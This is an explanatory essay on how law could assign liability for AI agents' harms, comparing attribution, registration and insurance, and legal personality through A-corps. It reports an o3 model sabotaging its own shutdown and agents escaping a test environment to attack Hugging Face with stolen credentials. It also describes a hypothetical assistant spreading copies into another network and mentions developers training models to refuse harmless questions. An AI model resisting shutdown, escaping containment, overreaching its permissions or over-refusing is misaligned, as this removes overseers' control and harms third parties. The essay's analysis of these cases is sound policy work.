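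Existing law has coped with some hard cases without a new legal category. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points to a lawsuit in which families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of wrongly denying care to elderly patients. They allege that the company relied on an AI model it knew was wrong 90% of the time. The judge allowed the lawsuit to continue and required UnitedHealth to disclose how the model worked.

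But the lane-keeping example shows a weakness in Ball's proposal, which combines "tool" and "agency law" without settling which prevails when they lead to different results. The driver is liable for her own carelessness, while an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if it took every precaution itself. If the bank is liable for everything its AI agent does within its scope, the customer recovers her £40. If the bank is liable only for using a tool carelessly, she probably doesn't.

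Case law also grows only when people sue and judges rule. Hardly anyone will sue over £40, and larger disputes often settle, as *Garcia* did. Ball suggests a new venue for disputes about AI agents, possibly an arbitration system with appeals to the civil courts. That would make small claims cheaper, but arbitrators usually decide in private and their decisions don't bind later cases, so the law would develop mainly through appeals. A body that publishes its decisions, as the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service does, would suit Ball's purpose better.

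### Judge the conduct as an employee's

Legislators could settle the £40 question with a one-sentence rule that a firm answers for its AI agent's act whenever it would have answered for the same act by an employee. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that existing doctrines can achieve much of this. They would use agency law, employers' liability and the rules on electronic contracts to attribute an AI agent's conduct to identifiable people and firms, without giving the agent any legal status.

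Rules that depend on intention need more thought. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model knows nothing in that sense, so a publisher might avoid liability by using software to write.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this. The law can presume that an AI agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can disregard intention and apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In both cases, the people and companies that design or use the agent are liable. Ayres and Balkin add that a firm should not obtain "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. For example, if the AI agent does a fiduciary's work,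 the firm should be held to the same high standard as a fiduciary.

Neither method is new. Gervais and Nay give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a landowner said he was joking when he agreed in writing to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, though a corporation has no mind.

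As Ayres and Balkin explain, the law takes into account what a person was thinking largely to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, because people who fear a mistaken conviction may not say things they are entitled to say. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

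The people who build the program, though, might fear damages and train it to refuse harmless questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin's standard reduces this danger because it requires reasonable safeguards, such as careful choice of training data, testing, filters and warnings, and does not make a developer pay for every false sentence. They would also keep the ordinary rules, with some adjustments, for a person who asks a model for text and then publishes it.

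Ayres and Balkin do not settle whether a court should apply the standard to the agent's act or to the bank's conduct. If the court judges the act, it asks whether a careful clerk would have given the customer the right date, and she recovers the £40. She may well not recover it if the court instead asks whether the bank chose, tested and monitored its agent carefully, which is her position already. Ayres and Balkin support both approaches in different places, but only the first fits their principle that firms should not get a lighter duty by switching to AI.

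Yao objects that judging whether an AI system's output was reasonable takes expertise in machine learning, which most judges and juries lack. This is a serious problem if the court has to examine how the model was trained, but much less so if it compares the output with an employee's work. Anyone can see the mistake when the screen showed Monday and the agent wrote Friday. The comparison is hard to make only for work that no employee could do, such as reacting to a thousand price changes a second.

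Banks might protest that attribution penalises them for using a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose that a bank handles 200,000 refunds a year, that its clerks carelessly give the wrong date in 1 case in 500, and that each error costs a customer £40. The bank owes

400 × £40 = £16,000

a year. An AI agent that errs in 1 case in 2,500 causes losses of

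80 × £40 = £3,200

Today, a bank that tested its agent carefully might leave its customers to bear that £3,200. Under attribution, the bank would pay it but still save £12,800 by switching, and every further improvement to the agent would increase that saving.

Attribution does not settle how the bank, the vendor and the model developer share the loss, which still matters to the bank but no longer to the customer.

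### Register the agent and insure it

A legal claim is worth little if the victim can't find the person responsible or that person can't pay. Cars created both problems, and most countries responded with number plates, driving licences and compulsory insurance. In Britain, an insurer-funded body also compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that AI agents need something comparable because tort, contract and agency law can't work without ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish what authority the agent had. Where an agent handles money or creates significant risks, there must also be funds to pay for the harm.

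The European Parliament suggested much of this for robots in a 2017 resolution. It asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for losses the insurance didn't cover, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The Commission never proposed such a scheme.

Current official work is more modest. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and do, keep people meaningfully accountable for it, and use technical controls. It doesn't license agents or create an insurance fund. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work in early 2026 on how software could prove which AI agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. Private firms don't have to follow the institute's standards unless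 a law or contract requires it.

A registered identity would add little for the refund agent, because everyone knows which bank runs it. It would be more useful in three situations described earlier. A bank could tell whether a shopping agent had its customer's permission to pay. A lender could trace a currency converter that its agent had found online. And a bank considering a refund agent could learn that another bank had switched off the same product after a fraud. The register could list the agent's developer, whom Lee calls a shadow principal, as well as the firm that deploys the agent.

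Deciding what to register is harder. A car remains one object for years, while an AI agent can run as several copies in the morning and none in the afternoon, and its vendor may replace the language model overnight. The practical answer is to register the firm and let it issue credentials to its agents, much as a company issues payment cards to staff. A fraudster running a free model on a rented computer will not register, but banks and shops could refuse to deal with agents that have no credentials.

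Licensing would go further by requiring someone to approve an agent before use. Legislators could limit it to the riskiest agents by borrowing the OCC's factors of potential consequences and "transfer of agency". But a licence certifies only the version tested. Yao similarly observes that a single permission prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting on its own for some time.

Insurance that spreads the £3,200 over 200,000 refunds would cost 1.6p per refund, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. Rare events are much harder to insure, because many agents run on the same few models. If fifty banks use the same refund agent and a fraudster discovers wording that works on all of them, the insurer may receive fifty claims in a week. Motor insurers don't have this problem, because most drivers won't crash on the same day. An insurer could cap its cover or charge more to banks that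 share a model. A public fund could take the losses above the cap, but taxpayers or other firms would then pay for them.

Liability insurance also pays only if the insured firm is liable, a limitation its supporters sometimes overlook. The customer with the £40 charge has no claim against the bank if it was careful, so the bank's insurer owes her nothing either. She would need a fund that pays regardless of fault, or a rule that attributes the agent's actions to the bank, so that the bank is liable and its insurance covers her claim.

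### Give it a company of its own

The law already recognises persons that aren't human. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) distinguishes the "fictional" legal personality of corporations from that of human beings. Fictional personality lets an organisation own property, make contracts and appear in court, without implying that it has feelings or moral worth. Software may already be able to run such an organisation, because according to Gervais and Nay, the law of several US states allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

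Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to build on this in *How to Count AIs*. In their opening story, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his slow home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the companies behind the remaining systems all deny that their systems did anything outside the user's settings.

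Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems. *Thin identity* means connecting each action to a human who may have to answer for it, which is also the aim of registration. *Thick identity* means working out which of the many copies and helpers count as one actor with one set of goals. They illustrate the second with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour.

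Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is run by AI agents and owned by humans named in a public record. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. A secret digital key proves that an action is the A-corp's. The AI agent that holds the key can issue narrower permissions to others, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission before dealing with them. The A-corp cannot later say that one of its agents exceeded its powers, because the law does not recognize the agents as separate from the A-corp.

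Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from self-interest. Whatever an AI agent is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. The agent with the key therefore has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid fines and damages that would use up its resources. A-corps that choose badly go bankrupt. The argument requires an AI agent to act as though it pursues goals, but not to be conscious.

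In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AI systems would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them if they had the right to hold property and enforce contracts.

The best argument for the A-corp is that people can't watch everything their agents do, so punishing only the people will miss some harm. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) gives the same three scholars' example of a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law holds the employee liable, and not necessarily the shareholders, because he knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out.

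It is uncertain whether AI agents would respond to a threat to their assets. Kolt doubts that fines deter software. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, explores whether fear of loss or a desire to build wealth might make agents more cautious, but makes no recommendation. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. The experiment shows a model pursuing a task against its operators' wishes, but it isn't evidence that the prospect of damages would have restrained the model. The model also resisted less when researchers told it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Financial incentives are poorly suited to a model whose behaviour changes so much with the wording, though later models may be more consistent.

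### Would it shield the people behind the agent?

Critics of legal personality for AI worry most that it would limit the liability of the humans behind it. An A-corp has limited liability, so its owners normally lose no more than they put in. Suppose the bank moves its refund desk into an A-corp with £10,000, and a fault costs 1,000 customers £40 each. Together they lose £40,000, but they can recover at most £10,000 from the A-corp. Unless they also have a claim against the bank, it loses only its £10,000, even though it could easily have paid them all in full.

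Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability still risk their stake, and that courts can already hold them personally liable in some circumstances, for instance when they have deliberately left the company with too little money. They add that making a human pay deters nobody if no human could practicably have prevented the harm. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that it was needed.

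The deterrence argument isn't convincing for a bank. Even if nobody there could have stopped a particular error, somebody decided whether to use the agent, for which tasks and for how many customers. A bank that has to pay for the errors will take them into account in those decisions. Compensation matters too, whether or not it deters anyone. Requiring an A-corp to carry enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do could address both concerns, but that requirement would then achieve much of what supporters of A-corps expect from legal personality.

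An older and more general worry appears in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), where the law professor Lynn LoPucki traces the threat to the combination of the powers that a legal entity gives an algorithm and the absence of humans from the entity.

Argentina may test these arguments first. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to declare in its charter that it is automated, include "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its assets for harm its agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personality would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues concede that his objection has force here, because the bill lacks a register, digital keys and disclosure of the ultimate owners, so a victim might never discover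 which company's agents had harmed her. They argue that with those additions, personality would become a way to control AI agents. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, Brakel (2026) calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" in *Should AIs be people too*.

Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Since 2022, Idaho has barred granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, among other things.

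These laws would stop a court from treating the refund agent as a person. They might not stop an A-corp, because there the legal person is a company run by software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed this by also barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. Legislators who want to keep a human behind every AI agent will need something like the Ohio wording, since a ban on personhood alone could still let software run a limited liability company.

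### Which gaps would each answer close?

| Answer | What it would close | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Let courts adapt the law | Scope gaps, one ruling at a time | Allocation gaps, because each new chain of suppliers raises fresh questions |
| Attribute the conduct to the firm | The scope gap in vicarious liability, and the fit gap in tests of intention | The allocation gap between bank, vendor and model developer |
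| Register and insure | Part of the allocation gap, by showing who is behind an agent and making sure they can pay | The scope gap, unless a fund pays without fault |
| Legal personality | The scope gap, because there would be someone to owe duties and face a lawsuit | The fit gap in sanctions, and a new allocation gap between the company and its owners |

Attribution and registration work best together, because attribution gives the customer a claim and registration helps her find the defendant. Legal personality is the only option that could leave the refund agent's customers worse off, since they can already sue a well-funded bank. It is more useful where agents from many sources act together and no solvent firm is answerable for them.

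None of the four would do much for bank supervision. Whatever the law called the agent, validators would still not know how many trials are enough, or senior managers what counts as reasonable steps.

### What officials have asked for

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026 that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are sufficient, and that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed".

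Breeden identified questions about payments that registration and identity schemes also try to answer, such as how users can securely authorise an agent to make several transactions and who is liable when one is wrong or fraudulent. She also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the goals of trading agents. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations that would show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

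Breeden's speech did not propose a new legal status for AI agents. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took it as a signal that the Bank saw a need for bespoke AI regulation, after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. That is a reasonable guess about where policy is heading, but Breeden's words were more tentative. The most concrete step, mentioned in a footnote, is a planned Treasury consultation on how payments regulation should adapt to payments that AI agents make.

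In a letter dated 23 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. Their main example was a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within days, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were AI agents that had escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) notes that the same acts by a human would probably have been criminal.

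The incident illustrates both the problem of thick identity and its limits. According to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), the letter says that outside researchers found a "swarm" of more than 1,200 OpenAI agents working together on complex projects as early as May. Whether they were one actor or 1,200 is debatable, but it was soon widely known which company had built and run them. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because it usually requires a guilty mind, and the agents' behaviour does not prove that anyone at OpenAI had one. Gervais and Nay would deal with such cases through offences of recklessness and endangerment, which depend on how people deployed the system.

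The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing by experts, government-led investigations of incidents with public findings, safety decisions free from profit pressure, and international cooperation to pace AI's advance. None of these demands concerns the legal status of AI agents. The attorneys general also insisted that a federal law not override state laws. If Congress agreed, Idaho and Utah could keep their bans on AI personhood and California its AB 316, and another state could still try the A-corp.
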